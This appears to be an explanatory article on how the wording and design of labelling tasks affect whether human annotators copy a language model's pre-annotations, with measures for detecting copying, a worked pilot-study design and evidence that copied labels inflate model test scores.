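# How to stop labellers from copying an unreliable model: task design and the wording of instructions

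## Labelling with a model's prediction in view

Data labelling, or annotation, means assigning categories to items such as texts, images and recordings. Companies and researchers use the labels to train or test machine-learning models, or to measure something in the items themselves. For a long time people produced most labels from scratch. Many were crowd workers, who do short paid tasks on online platforms. Large language models (LLMs) can now label text from a written instruction, so in many projects a model labels first and a person checks. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes a shift from people generating labels to people auditing a machine's labels.

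Checking a model's label takes less work than labelling from scratch, but many workers adopt the model's label even when it is wrong. The requester (the person or organisation that commissions the labels) can influence how often this happens through the wording of the instructions, the form of the question, the order of answering, and the effort that answering takes.

### The task and a running example

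Prediction-based labelling is any task in which a worker labels an item after seeing, or while reasoning about, a model's prediction for it. For example, a news site wants to know which of its readers' comments are toxic. One comment reads, "Brilliant plan from the council. Did a toddler draw it up?", and a model predicts "not toxic". The worker reads instructions on what "toxic" means and what to do with the prediction, then chooses a label. The site uses that label to decide whether to hide the comment, to train the next model, or to evaluate the current one.

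A pre-annotation is a label that a model supplies in advance for a worker to accept, change or reject. The site's instructions might read as follows.

> 1. Each comment comes with a label from an AI model.
> 2. Your job is to make sure that every comment has the right label.
> 3. "Toxic" means rude, dismissive or hostile in a way that could make a reasonable reader feel unwelcome.
> 4. This comment is not toxic, according to the AI. Is this correct?
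> 5. If you change the label, write one sentence to explain why.

The definition of "toxic" shortens one written for discussions among programmers in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026). The question in line 4 follows the wording that *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used with 2,784 participants who checked emissions figures in company reports.

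Nothing in the sheet is unusual, but much of it is questionable. It doesn't mention that the model makes mistakes, or make clear whether "the right label" means the worker's own view or a judgement of the model's output. The question about the AI's label comes before the question about the comment, and workers have to write a sentence if they disagree with the model. These are matters of framing, meaning how the instructions describe the model and the worker's job while the predictions stay the same.

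### Copying and agreement

Copying means giving the model's label because the model gave it. An independent label comes from a worker who has not seen the model's prediction for that item. Copying is hard to detect because the requester can see that a worker's label matches the model's, but not why.

People can agree very closely with no suggestion in view. For *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), two annotators labelled comments on videos as toxic or non-toxic, each working alone, and agreed on 94% of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.87. (Both knew the videos and shared a definition, which helps.)

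People can also agree with a model without seeing its labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 LLMs and three doctoral students separately label the same texts in 14 classification tasks from political science. In the seven tasks on which the students agreed most, the models matched a student about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed on the text, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. So a labeller's rate of agreement with a model depends a great deal on how many easy items the batch contains, and the hard items tend to be hard for both labeller and model.

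The agreement rate alone can't show whether a worker is copying the model, because agreement also rises when both make mistakes on the same hard comments. Suppose that the model and a worker each label 90 of 100 comments correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82 comments, of which both get 81 right and 1 wrong. If the worker instead copies the model on a random third of the comments and judges the rest alone, agreement rises to 88. A different worker copies nothing but tends to make mistakes on the same hard comments as the model, so that both are wrong together on 4 comments instead of 1. That worker also agrees with the model on 88. Both workers are still right on 90 comments, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them either, and some comparison with independent labels is needed.

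Agreement among the workers may also overstate quality when everyone saw the same pre-annotations, as Beck and colleagues point out. If three workers each mislabel one comment in ten, independently, the majority is wrong on about 28 comments in a thousand. If all three copy a model with the same error rate, they agree on every comment, and the majority is wrong on 100 in a thousand.

### Why workers copy

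Anchoring is the influence of a first value or label on a later judgement. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of workers who judge whether products match the search "paella pan". After a run of products unrelated to kitchens, they are more likely to accept an ordinary saucepan. Similarly, a worker who sees "not toxic" beside the council comment starts from that label and may then read the comment as a harmless joke about a plan. This can happen even if the worker doesn't trust the model, and a label chosen by coin toss could have a similar effect.

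Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, so it matters where labellers think a label came from. Research reviewed by Beck and colleagues suggests that the bias grows when a system has already performed well. It also describes algorithm aversion, in which people who have watched a system make mistakes may turn against it even when it outperforms humans overall. In Beck and colleagues' own experiment, participants with a favourable attitude to AI left more of its errors uncorrected than sceptical participants did. The task used emissions figures with objectively right answers, so the difference was not just a matter of taste.

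Workers may also copy a model to save effort, even if they think poorly of it. Draws and colleagues use the term "satisficing" for doing the minimum that a task requires. Under the news site's instructions, a worker who accepts "not toxic" clicks once, while a worker who rejects it must also write a sentence. Munir and colleagues likewise report that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work that disagreeing takes.

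Munir and colleagues also describe workers who guess what the requester wants, because they may not be paid for a label that differs from it. A worker who takes "according to the AI" as a hint about the expected answer copies the model's label to be safe, a motive that doesn't fit neatly into any of the descriptions above.

Anchoring, automation bias and saving effort can all lead a worker to label the council comment "not toxic", so the data can't distinguish them, but they need different remedies. Two-stage answering, in which the worker answers alone, then sees the prediction and may revise, addresses anchoring. Changing the description of the model addresses automation bias, and dropping the compulsory sentence addresses effort. A warning that the model makes mistakes should have little effect on a worker who already assumes it does and wants to finish early.

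### Two purposes of a label

Whether copying does any harm depends on what the requester wants the label for.

Often the aim is to make the final labels as accurate as possible. Rahman and colleagues labelled more than 124,000 GitHub conversations. A small LLM labelled every conversation, and a second program flagged those whose label was probably wrong. People reviewed only the flagged conversations, roughly 1.5% of the total, and their labels were final. In a pipeline like this, it hardly matters whether a reviewer who keeps a correct prediction would have reached the same label alone.

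The goal is then appropriate reliance: following the model when it is right and one's own judgement when the model is wrong. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. An instruction can reduce over-reliance and still make the labels worse. Suppose that a sterner version of the site's instructions leads a worker to reject five more wrong predictions, and ten more right ones as well. With only two labels to choose from, the site has gained five correct labels and lost ten. The instruction has moved the worker's acceptance threshold, meaning how readily the worker accepts predictions in general, whether they are right or wrong. It has not improved discrimination, which is how well the worker tells right predictions from wrong ones. (Where the answer is a number, researchers often measure reliance as the weight of advice, the share of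 the distance from the worker's first estimate to the model's that the worker moves after seeing it.)

In other projects, the requester wants an independent human judgement. The news site may want to test its model, or to learn what its readers find offensive. Any influence from the prediction then contaminates the labels, even when it leads labellers to the correct one. If the site used the five-line sheet above to test its model, every error that labellers copied would count as a correct prediction.

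In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They found that classifiers trained on LLM labels could outperform classifiers trained on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. They still tested the classifiers on 1,200 comments labelled by crowd workers, and concluded that humans "remain essential as evaluators". To check the crowd's labels, they had an expert relabel 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers, and the expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3%. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring attributes of speakers from text, also kept annotators' first judgements independent by showing them the model's output only afterwards.

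For the council comment, the two purposes lead to different instructions. A site that wants the best final label could write:

> The AI's label is right for most comments and wrong for some. Keep it where it is right and change it where it is wrong.

A site that wants an independent judgement has no use for that line, or for any line about the AI. It should take the prediction off the screen and ask:

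> Do you find this comment toxic?

Labels collected to clean a dataset can cause trouble when another team later uses the dataset to test new models, unaware that the workers could see a model's answer while labelling. Draws and colleagues recommend that requesters document the biases that may have affected their data. Adding a column that records whether the worker saw a prediction before answering would take almost no effort and would give later users this information.

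### What "fallible" means in 2026

For many text tasks, human labels are no longer more reliable than a model's, although older advice on machine-assisted labelling tends to assume they are. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people and more than 40 LLM configurations to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, and one person did better, at 95.7%. The majority vote of the human annotators scored 86.2%, and the better half of them averaged 78.5%.

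The comparison somewhat favours the models, since it sets the best of many configurations against an average of people, and Hartmann had removed the hopelessly ambiguous cases beforehand. Even so, if a person with 78.5% accuracy and a model with 94.5% make unrelated errors, the model is right almost five times as often as the person on the items where they disagree. A requester who wants accurate final labels will therefore probably get worse ones by telling such workers to trust their own judgement over the model's.

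Nakamura and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent advantage for the models. They gave 165 crowd workers 20 texts each, half of which were those the models disagreed on most, and measured how closely workers and models matched the three doctoral students. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.329 and the crowd 0.199. The models came closer to the students in 11 of the 14 tasks, but in one about "Western dysfunction" the crowd scored twice as high as the models, 0.432 against 0.215. The students had no special training in the tasks, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than a score against known answers.

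A model that is more accurate than the average worker can still make exactly the errors that the requester needs workers to catch. Rahman and colleagues ran Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, on 898 GitHub conversations that people had already labelled. It classified all 696 non-toxic conversations correctly but found only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. A worker who copied every prediction would be about 89% accurate but would miss half of the toxic conversations, which the labelling is meant to find.

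Other models make the opposite error and flag too much. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), an LLM labelled hate speech with an accuracy of 0.866, close to the GitHub figure, but it marked 748 non-hateful texts as hateful and only 270 hateful texts as non-hateful. Errors can also be concentrated in particular subjects. Some of the LLM set-ups that Hakimi and colleagues tried flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition. A news site needs workers to look hard at "not toxic" labels if its model misses toxic comments, and at "toxic" labels if it flags too many.

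Some apparent errors come from the instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague set of coding rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and crowd workers also disagreed less. The council comment has the same problem. Under the Balkan study's definition, sarcastic jabs at groups are toxic, so the model's "not toxic" is a mistake, but line 3 of the news site's sheet does not mention sarcasm. A worker who accepts the model's label may be copying it, or may be following the site's definition as written.

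## How to tell copying from agreement, and how to test an instruction

Suppose 75 of 100 workers label the council comment "not toxic" after seeing the model's "not toxic". To estimate how many of them copied, the site needs to know how workers label the comment without seeing a prediction. It can ask other workers, who never see the prediction, or the same workers before they see it. It can instead compare the final labels with an expert's correct ones, though this measures how many labels are correct rather than how many were copied.

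### Excess agreement

The simplest measure relies on other workers. The site randomly assigns some workers to a control group, which sees the comments without predictions. For any label *m* it then calculates:

> Excess agreement = (share of workers who give *m* when shown *m*) − (share who give *m* when shown nothing)

If 55 of 100 workers in the control group call the council comment "not toxic", excess agreement is 75% − 55%, or 20 percentage points.

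The two workers each agreed with the model on 88 of 100 comments. One copied a random third of the model's labels, and the other made mistakes on the same hard comments as the model. If neither had seen the predictions, the copier would have agreed with the model on only 82 comments, while the other worker would still have agreed on 88. Excess agreement is therefore 6 points for the copier and zero for the other worker.

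Six points of excess agreement can mean that a worker copies a third of the time, because most of the copied labels are ones the worker would have given anyway. If a share *k* of the answers are copies, and the control group gives the model's label at a rate *q*, then excess agreement equals *k*(1 − *q*). Dividing it by 1 − *q* gives the share of copies, which here is 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or one third. For the council comment it is 0.20 ÷ 0.45, or about 44%. This assumes that nobody reacts against the model, since workers who choose "toxic" because the AI said otherwise cancel out some of the copiers. Excess agreement also includes workers who reread the comment because of the prediction and changed their minds for good reasons, so it helps to calculate it separately for predictions known to be wrong.

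Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) included a control group of this kind in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They asked 1,250 people, including 252 who had no model, to estimate the prices of New York apartments. For two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, the model's price was far too high, and people who saw it gave higher prices than the control group did. Without the control group, the researchers couldn't have known whether people would overprice such apartments on their own.

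### Weight of advice

A control group shows how much copying there is in a group, but not who copied. For that, the site needs each worker's first answer. If the answer is a number, such as a toxicity score from 0 to 100, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

> Weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| ÷ |*m* − *u*₁|

Here *u*₁ is the worker's first score, *m* is the model's score and *u*₂ is the worker's final score. A worker who starts at 70, sees the model's 20 and settles on 45 has moved 25 of the 50 points, so the weight is 0.5. (The appendix of a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, prints this fraction upside down.)

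The final score alone would be misleading. Suppose two workers both finish at 25, close to the model's 20. One started at 70 and has a weight of 0.9, while the other started at 25 and has a weight of 0.

If the first score equals the model's, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. The worker had no distance to move, so the answer holds no information about whether that worker would have followed the model. First scores very close to the model's cause trouble too. In an experiment on ways of presenting an LLM's advice, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had a participant who first guessed that a jar held 600 beans, saw the advice of 544, and then answered 4,480. That gives a weight of −69.3, and they dropped all values beyond 5 in either direction. (The minus sign appears if one leaves out the absolute values, which is usually better, because the formula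 above would count a move away from the advice as following it.)

Different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. An average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half of the workers adopted the model's number and half ignored it. Bo and colleagues found weights bunched towards the two ends of the scale in most of their conditions. Participants moved at least slightly towards the advice in 79.7% of trials, more than halfway in 60.7%, and almost all the way in 32.7%. Any of these figures could be reported as the "reliance rate", so a requester should choose the cut-off before looking at the results.

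With only two labels, the weight of advice is 1 if a worker who initially disagreed with the model switches to its label, 0 if the worker doesn't switch, and undefined if the two agreed from the start. Its average over the initial disagreements is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person ended up with the system's answer.

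### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

The switch fraction lumps together switches that correct an error and switches that create one. Bo and colleagues separate them with three measures, again using only the items on which the first answer differed from the model's:

> RLR (relative LLM reliance) = times the worker followed a right prediction ÷ disagreements in which the model was right
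>
> RSR (relative self-reliance) = times the worker resisted a wrong prediction ÷ disagreements in which the model was wrong
>
> ARR (appropriate reliance ratio) = RLR ÷ (1 − RSR)

1 − RSR is the rate at which workers follow wrong predictions, so an ARR of 1 means they follow the model equally often whether it is right or wrong. A ratio above 1 means they follow it more often when it is right.

Not all researchers define these rates the same way. Schemmer and colleagues' original version of RSR, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, includes only items on which the person's first answer was correct. This restriction makes no difference for the news site, because with two labels a worker who disagrees with a wrong prediction must be right. With five labels, the worker and the model can give different wrong answers. Bo and colleagues credit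 a person who keeps their own wrong answer instead of adopting the model's, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude this case.

All these measures need a first answer, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. But asking for it changes the task. Bo and colleagues note that answering alone first may make people think harder about the advice. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for estimates in advance, people who could see the model's inner workings corrected its mistakes better than in two earlier experiments without that step. If the site normally shows the prediction from the start, a pilot with first answers may underestimate how much its workers copy, and a control group would be better.

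### Undercorrection and overcorrection

Beck and colleagues, whose participants checked emissions figures, used two measures that need neither a first answer nor a control group:

> Undercorrection = wrong predictions that the worker accepts ÷ all wrong predictions shown
>
> Overcorrection = right predictions that the worker rejects ÷ all right predictions shown

Both are easy to measure, since the requester only needs to mix in some items with known correct labels. But undercorrection can overstate copying, because it includes mistakes that workers would have made without the model. Suppose that the model wrongly labels 200 sarcastic comments "not toxic". Working alone, workers would miss the sarcasm in 100 of them. They spot it in the other 100 but accept the model's label on 50 of those. Undercorrection is 150 ÷ 200, or 75%, although the workers overrode their own judgement on only a quarter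 of the comments. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies measured over-reliance in roughly this way, so people who would have made the same mistake alone counted as over-relying.

| Measure | First answer from the same worker? | Control group without predictions? | Known correct labels? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excess agreement | No | Yes | Only to separate right from wrong predictions |
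| Weight of advice, switch fraction | Yes | No | No |
| RLR, RSR, ARR | Yes | No | Yes |
| Undercorrection, overcorrection | No | No | Yes |

Asking workers how much they trust the model can't replace any of these. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people reported more confidence in a simple model whose workings they could see than in a complex one with hidden workings, but followed both equally closely.

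### Acceptance threshold and discrimination

The effect of an instruction is easy to misread, even with good measures. Suppose the site collects first answers and looks at 200 disagreements, 100 in which the model is right and 100 in which it is wrong. Workers follow the model in 60 cases where it is right and 50 where it is wrong. The site then adds a warning that the AI makes mistakes, and on a similar batch they follow it in 45 and 35.

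Workers made the correct decision in 110 of the 200 disagreements both before the warning (60 + 50) and after it (45 + 65), because they resisted 15 more wrong predictions and 15 more right ones. ARR still rises from 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 1.20 to 0.45 ÷ 0.35 = 1.29, which looks like an improvement.

An instruction can change how well workers tell right predictions from wrong ones, and how readily they accept predictions in general. Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception, measures the two separately. It assumes that each prediction seems more or less plausible to the worker, who accepts it if the plausibility is above some threshold. Right predictions tend to seem more plausible than wrong ones. The sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the worker tells them apart, as the distance between the average plausibility of right and wrong predictions in standard deviations. *Theoretical,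 Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains this measure for people who use a decision aid. A separate measure, *c*, describes the threshold.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply this to people who receive a model's advice, treating the rate of following right advice as the hit rate and the rate of following wrong advice as the false-alarm rate. In terms of the measures above:

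> *d′* = *z*(RLR) − *z*(1 − RSR)
>
> *c* = −½ × [*z*(RLR) + *z*(1 − RSR)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25, 45% becomes −0.13 and 35% becomes −0.39. A worker with a negative *c* tends to accept predictions, and one with a positive *c* tends to reject them.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
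| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the model when it is right (RLR) | 60% | 45% |
| Follows the model when it is wrong (1 − RSR) | 50% | 35% |
| ARR | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Threshold (*c*) | −0.13 | 0.26 |
| Correct decisions, model right in 50% of disagreements | 55% | 55% |
| Correct decisions, model right in 90% of disagreements | 59% | 47% |

The warning moved the worker's threshold for accepting predictions but barely changed their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. A *d′* of 0.25 is poor in any case. Given one right and one wrong prediction chosen at random, the worker would find the right one more plausible only about 57% of the time.

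ARR rises because it is a ratio, and taking 15 points off both rates shrinks the smaller one by a larger proportion. The effect grows as workers become more suspicious. With *d′* still at 0.25, workers who followed only 5% of wrong predictions would follow about 8% of right ones. Their ARR would be about 1.6, although they would be ignoring nearly all of the model's predictions.

Eyewitness researchers have met the same problem. For decades they judged police line-ups by the diagnosticity ratio, the rate of correctly identifying the culprit divided by the rate of wrongly identifying an innocent suspect. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* cites findings that this ratio rises as witnesses become more reluctant to pick anyone. A line-up could therefore score better just by making witnesses more cautious.

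The formula for sensitivity, *d′*, assumes that plausibility varies equally among right and wrong predictions. If it doesn't, a change in threshold can also shift *d′*, as *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* warns, so a small change in *d′* is weak evidence of better or worse discrimination. The formula also fails when a rate is 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. Such rates are common when each worker sees only a few items. A common fix, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), is to add 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases, so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11.

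Whether a higher threshold does harm depends on how often the model is right when it and the worker disagree. If *p* is that share, then:

> Correct decisions = *p* × RLR + (1 − *p*) × RSR

At *p* = 90%, the workers are right in 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 59% of disagreements before the warning, and in 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 47% after it. At *p* = 10%, the same warning would raise the figure from 51% to 63%. The same change in workers' behaviour can therefore help or harm depending on *p*, so a requester needs at least a rough estimate of *p* before choosing an instruction.

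People can have a good ARR and still make many wrong decisions, as they did in Berger and colleagues' data. Across ten datasets, from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews, the person disagreed with the AI and the AI was right in 21% of cases, while in 13% they disagreed and the AI was wrong. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong. That gives an ARR of 1.7, but they decided correctly in only about 52% of disagreements, when accepting the AI's answer every time would have given about 62%. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and also too reluctant to take it. A warning would have made them more reluctant.

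### A pilot for one line of the instructions

The site can test the warning before using it on the full batch. One group of workers gets the five-line sheet as it stands. The other group gets the same sheet with "The AI makes mistakes" added to line 1. If a second line also changed, the site couldn't tell which change had an effect.

The site should assign the warning at random by worker, not by comment, because a worker who has read it once will remember it for the next comment. Workers in both arms should see the same comments with the same predictions, as in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, which varied only how the model was presented. The researchers also barred participants in one experiment from joining the next, which would be sensible for a site that plans several pilots.

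Suppose each worker labels 40 comments with known correct labels, and the model is wrong on 10 of them. The main outcome is undercorrection on those 10, meaning how often workers give the model's wrong label. Some workers would make the same mistakes unaided, but random assignment spreads them evenly between the arms, so the difference between the arms still measures the effect of the warning. Workers therefore don't need to give a first answer before seeing the prediction. A third arm that saw no predictions would show how much copying remains. If 30% of workers mislabel these comments unaided, a fall in undercorrection from 50% to 40% halves the excess agreement, from 20 points to 10.

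The other 30 comments matter just as much, because without them the site couldn't tell a better warning from one that makes workers reject everything.

#### How many workers

Suppose that the site wants to be able to detect a fall from 50% to 40%. It accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real (80% power). If every judgement came from a different worker, the number needed in each arm would be:

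> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.50 − 0.40)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, since a difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. Adding 0.84 puts the expected result far enough beyond that threshold for 80% of pilots to pass it. The middle bracket is the random variation in yes-or-no answers at the two rates. The last term is the difference to detect, and because it is squared, small differences require many more judgements. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take about 1,562 per arm.

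But each worker makes ten judgements about wrong predictions, and these resemble one another because some people accept nearly everything while others argue with it all. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from such lasting differences between workers. At 0, ten answers from one worker are as informative as ten answers from ten workers, and at 1 they are worth no more than a single answer. To allow for this, the site multiplies the number of judgements by the design effect:

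> Design effect = 1 + (judgements per worker − 1) × intraclass correlation

With ten judgements per worker and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The site then needs 385 × 2.8 = 1,078 judgements per arm, which takes 108 workers, or 216 for the whole pilot.

The correlation of 0.2 is a guess. At 0.1 the pilot would need 74 workers per arm, and at 0.4 it would need 178. Earlier batches, if the site has kept them, are the best source for a better figure. Beck and colleagues estimated their design effect, 1.25, from existing annotations of the same kind of table. Bo and colleagues appear not to have allowed for correlation. They needed about 200 answers per condition for each task and recruited 100 people to give two each. With a correlation of 0.2 they would have needed 120 people.

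Giving each worker more comments reduces the number of workers needed, but only up to a point. With 50 wrong predictions per worker instead of ten, the site would still need 84 workers per arm, and adding more comments would never bring that number below 77.

#### Reading the result

The analysis also has to group answers by worker. A simple way is to calculate each worker's undercorrection rate and compare the averages of the two sets of 108 workers. The site could also use a permutation test, as Bo and colleagues did. This test shuffles the workers between the arms thousands of times and counts how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. The shuffling should keep each worker's answers together, or the result will look more certain than it is.

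A pilot this small cannot settle whether discrimination changed. The margin of error on the difference in *d′* between the arms could be as wide as ±0.25, as large as *d′* itself in the earlier example. The site can say with some confidence that workers accept fewer wrong predictions, but only tentatively that they have become better at spotting them.

The pilot also contains more model errors than ordinary work does. This is normal in experiments, because otherwise each worker would have to label a great many items to meet a few mistakes. Beck and colleagues, for example, scored their participants on seven tables, four of which had a wrong pre-annotation. But the higher error rate distorts overall accuracy. Suppose that the warning reduces undercorrection from 50% to 40% and raises overcorrection from 5% to 8%. In the pilot, where the model is right on 75% of the comments, accuracy rises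 from 83.8% to 84.0%. If the model is right on 90% of the site's real comments, the same changes lower accuracy from 90.5% to 88.8%. The site should therefore weight the two correction rates by the model's real accuracy before it adopts the new line.

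## What workers do when a model's label is on the screen

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared workers who saw an LLM's suggestions with a control group who saw none. They hired 410 crowd workers to label quotes from recorded conversations, and registered their hypotheses in advance. (The abstract in the conference proceedings gives the number as 350.)

The main dataset was 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York in 2022 about the pandemic and the vaccine. Workers chose from 20 labels, such as "Employers" (as an influence on a health decision) or "Mistrust or Skepticism" (towards the vaccine). A quote could have several labels or none. Before starting, workers had to spend at least three minutes reading the definitions. Five workers labelled each quote in every condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

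The control group saw only the quotes. Another group saw a list of GPT-4's labels after each quote, headed "Suggested tags:", and another saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI:". For a further group, the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in colour among the answer options. The instructions told everyone who got suggestions that they "may use" them "to assist your annotation". Schroeder and colleagues also tried a plain list of labels from Llama 3.1, and they used 200 quotes from conversations in Boston to repeat the comparison between a plain list and no suggestions.

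| What workers saw (New York quotes) | Seconds per quote | Suggested labels that at least 3 of 5 workers gave | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No suggestions | 54.3 | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4's labels, plain list | 78.0 | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's labels, "from AI" | 78.8 | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's labels, highlighted | 66.2 | 81–87% | 56–65% | 38% |
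| Llama's labels, plain list | 91.1 | 65% | 53% | 30% |

The ranges cover all three ways of showing GPT-4's labels. The first row compares the unaided workers with GPT-4. The workers' majority label matched GPT-4's 40% of the time when they had not seen GPT-4's labels and more than 80% of the time when they had, so excess agreement was 41 to 47 percentage points.

Individual workers may have changed less than the majorities did, because a majority vote can turn a moderate shift in opinion into a large one. The average number of votes for a suggested label is the sum of the shares that got at least one, two, three, four and five votes. The table has the last three shares, and the first two must lie between the three-vote share and 100%. Dividing the sum by five shows that the average worker gave between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's labels without seeing them, and between 65% and 78% after seeing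 them.

These workers took 12 to 37 seconds longer with suggestions than without, although requesters often use pre-annotation to save time. On the Boston quotes, the average rose from 72.2 to 84.4 seconds. Part of the increase may come from an additional question that asked workers to rate the suggestions.

Workers still rated the suggestions favourably, giving them an average of 1.24 on a scale from 0 (not helpful or accurate) to 2 (helpful or accurate overall). On the New York quotes, workers with suggestions also reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers, with small to medium effects. But they did no better or worse on the check questions mixed in with the quotes, where about 12% of answers were wrong. These questions had obvious answers, so they could identify workers who weren't reading but not those who copied suggestions on hard quotes.

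### The words "from AI"

The workers' majority label matched GPT-4's between 81% and 87% of the time under all three formats, so adding "from AI" changed the match rate by at most six points. The phrase also added less than a second per quote and made no notable difference to how helpful workers found the suggestions.

Naming the machine had less effect than we would expect if workers copied mainly because they trusted machines. But workers who saw "Suggested tags:" may well have guessed that software produced the tags, in which case the extra words gave them no new information. The experiment had no group who believed that the suggestions came from a person. It also didn't test a warning, because "from AI" describes where a label comes from and not how often it is wrong.

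Line 1 of the news site's instructions reads, "Each comment comes with a label from an AI model." The site has good reason to tell workers this, but it shouldn't expect them to check the labels more carefully as a result.

### Inflated test scores

Schroeder and colleagues next treated the workers' majority labels as an answer key and calculated each model's F1 score, which falls when a model gives wrong labels or misses correct ones, and equals 1 for a perfect match. Across the 20 labels, GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the key from unaided workers and 0.79 against the key from workers who had seen GPT-4's list. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers had seen Llama's list.

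The model's labels for the quotes were the same in both tests. GPT-4's score on "Health Education & Support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76, the largest increase, while its score on "Discussion of post-pandemic future" stayed at 0.81.

The same thing could happen to the news site. For a single label such as "toxic", the score is:

> F1 = 2 × toxic comments correctly flagged ÷ (comments flagged + comments that are toxic in the answer key)

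Suppose the site tests its model on 1,000 comments, of which 200 are toxic. The model flags 100 of these and nothing else, so its F1 is 200 ÷ 300, or 0.67. If workers make the answer key with the predictions in view, and accept "not toxic" for 60 of the 100 toxic comments that the model missed, the key will contain 140 toxic comments and the model's F1 will rise to 200 ÷ 240, or 0.83. The site would also conclude that 14% of its comments are toxic, when the true figure is 20%.

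Copied labels can also hide that another model is better. Suppose a second model flags the same 100 toxic comments as the first, plus 60 of those the first model missed. Against a correct key, its F1 would be 0.89. But the copied key labels about 36 of those 60 comments "not toxic", so the second model is marked wrong for correctly flagging them. Its F1 is then 248 ÷ 300, or 0.83, and the people running the site see no reason to switch.

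In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2025) found that the quality of GPT-4's annotations varied considerably from task to task, and argued that requesters need human labels to check them. If the people providing those labels see GPT-4's first, the check partly compares GPT-4 with itself.

Some of the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 may be real improvement, though. Unaided workers with 20 labels to consider will overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them. In *WhoSaidIt*, an LLM found examples that annotators had missed, such as an Italian speaker who reveals a vegetarian diet by remarking that something doesn't look vegetarian. The conversation quotes had no known correct labels, so Schroeder and colleagues couldn't separate useful reminders from copied mistakes.

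#### A test with two parsers

An older experiment on grammar comes closer to separating them. A parser is a program that works out a sentence's structure by linking each word to the word it depends on and naming the relation, such as subject or object. Researchers have often built parser test sets by having people correct a parser's output. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) made three answer keys for the same 360 sentences. For the first, people annotated from scratch and others reviewed their work. For the other two, people corrected a parser's output, Turbo's for one key and RBG's for the other. The researchers then scored both parsers on all three keys. The figures are the percentage of words for which the parser got both the link and the relation right.

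| How people made the answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotated from scratch, then reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored equally well on the answer key that people made from scratch, but each beat the other by three to four points on the key made by correcting its own output. Better labels can't explain that, because they would not put Turbo ahead on one key and RBG ahead on the other. Each parser also scored two or three points higher on the key corrected from the other's output than on the from-scratch key, since parsers tend to make some of the same mistakes. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the answer key, Llama's F1 was 0.62, well above either model's score against unaided workers. Labels made with one LLM's help could therefore raise other LLMs'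 scores too.

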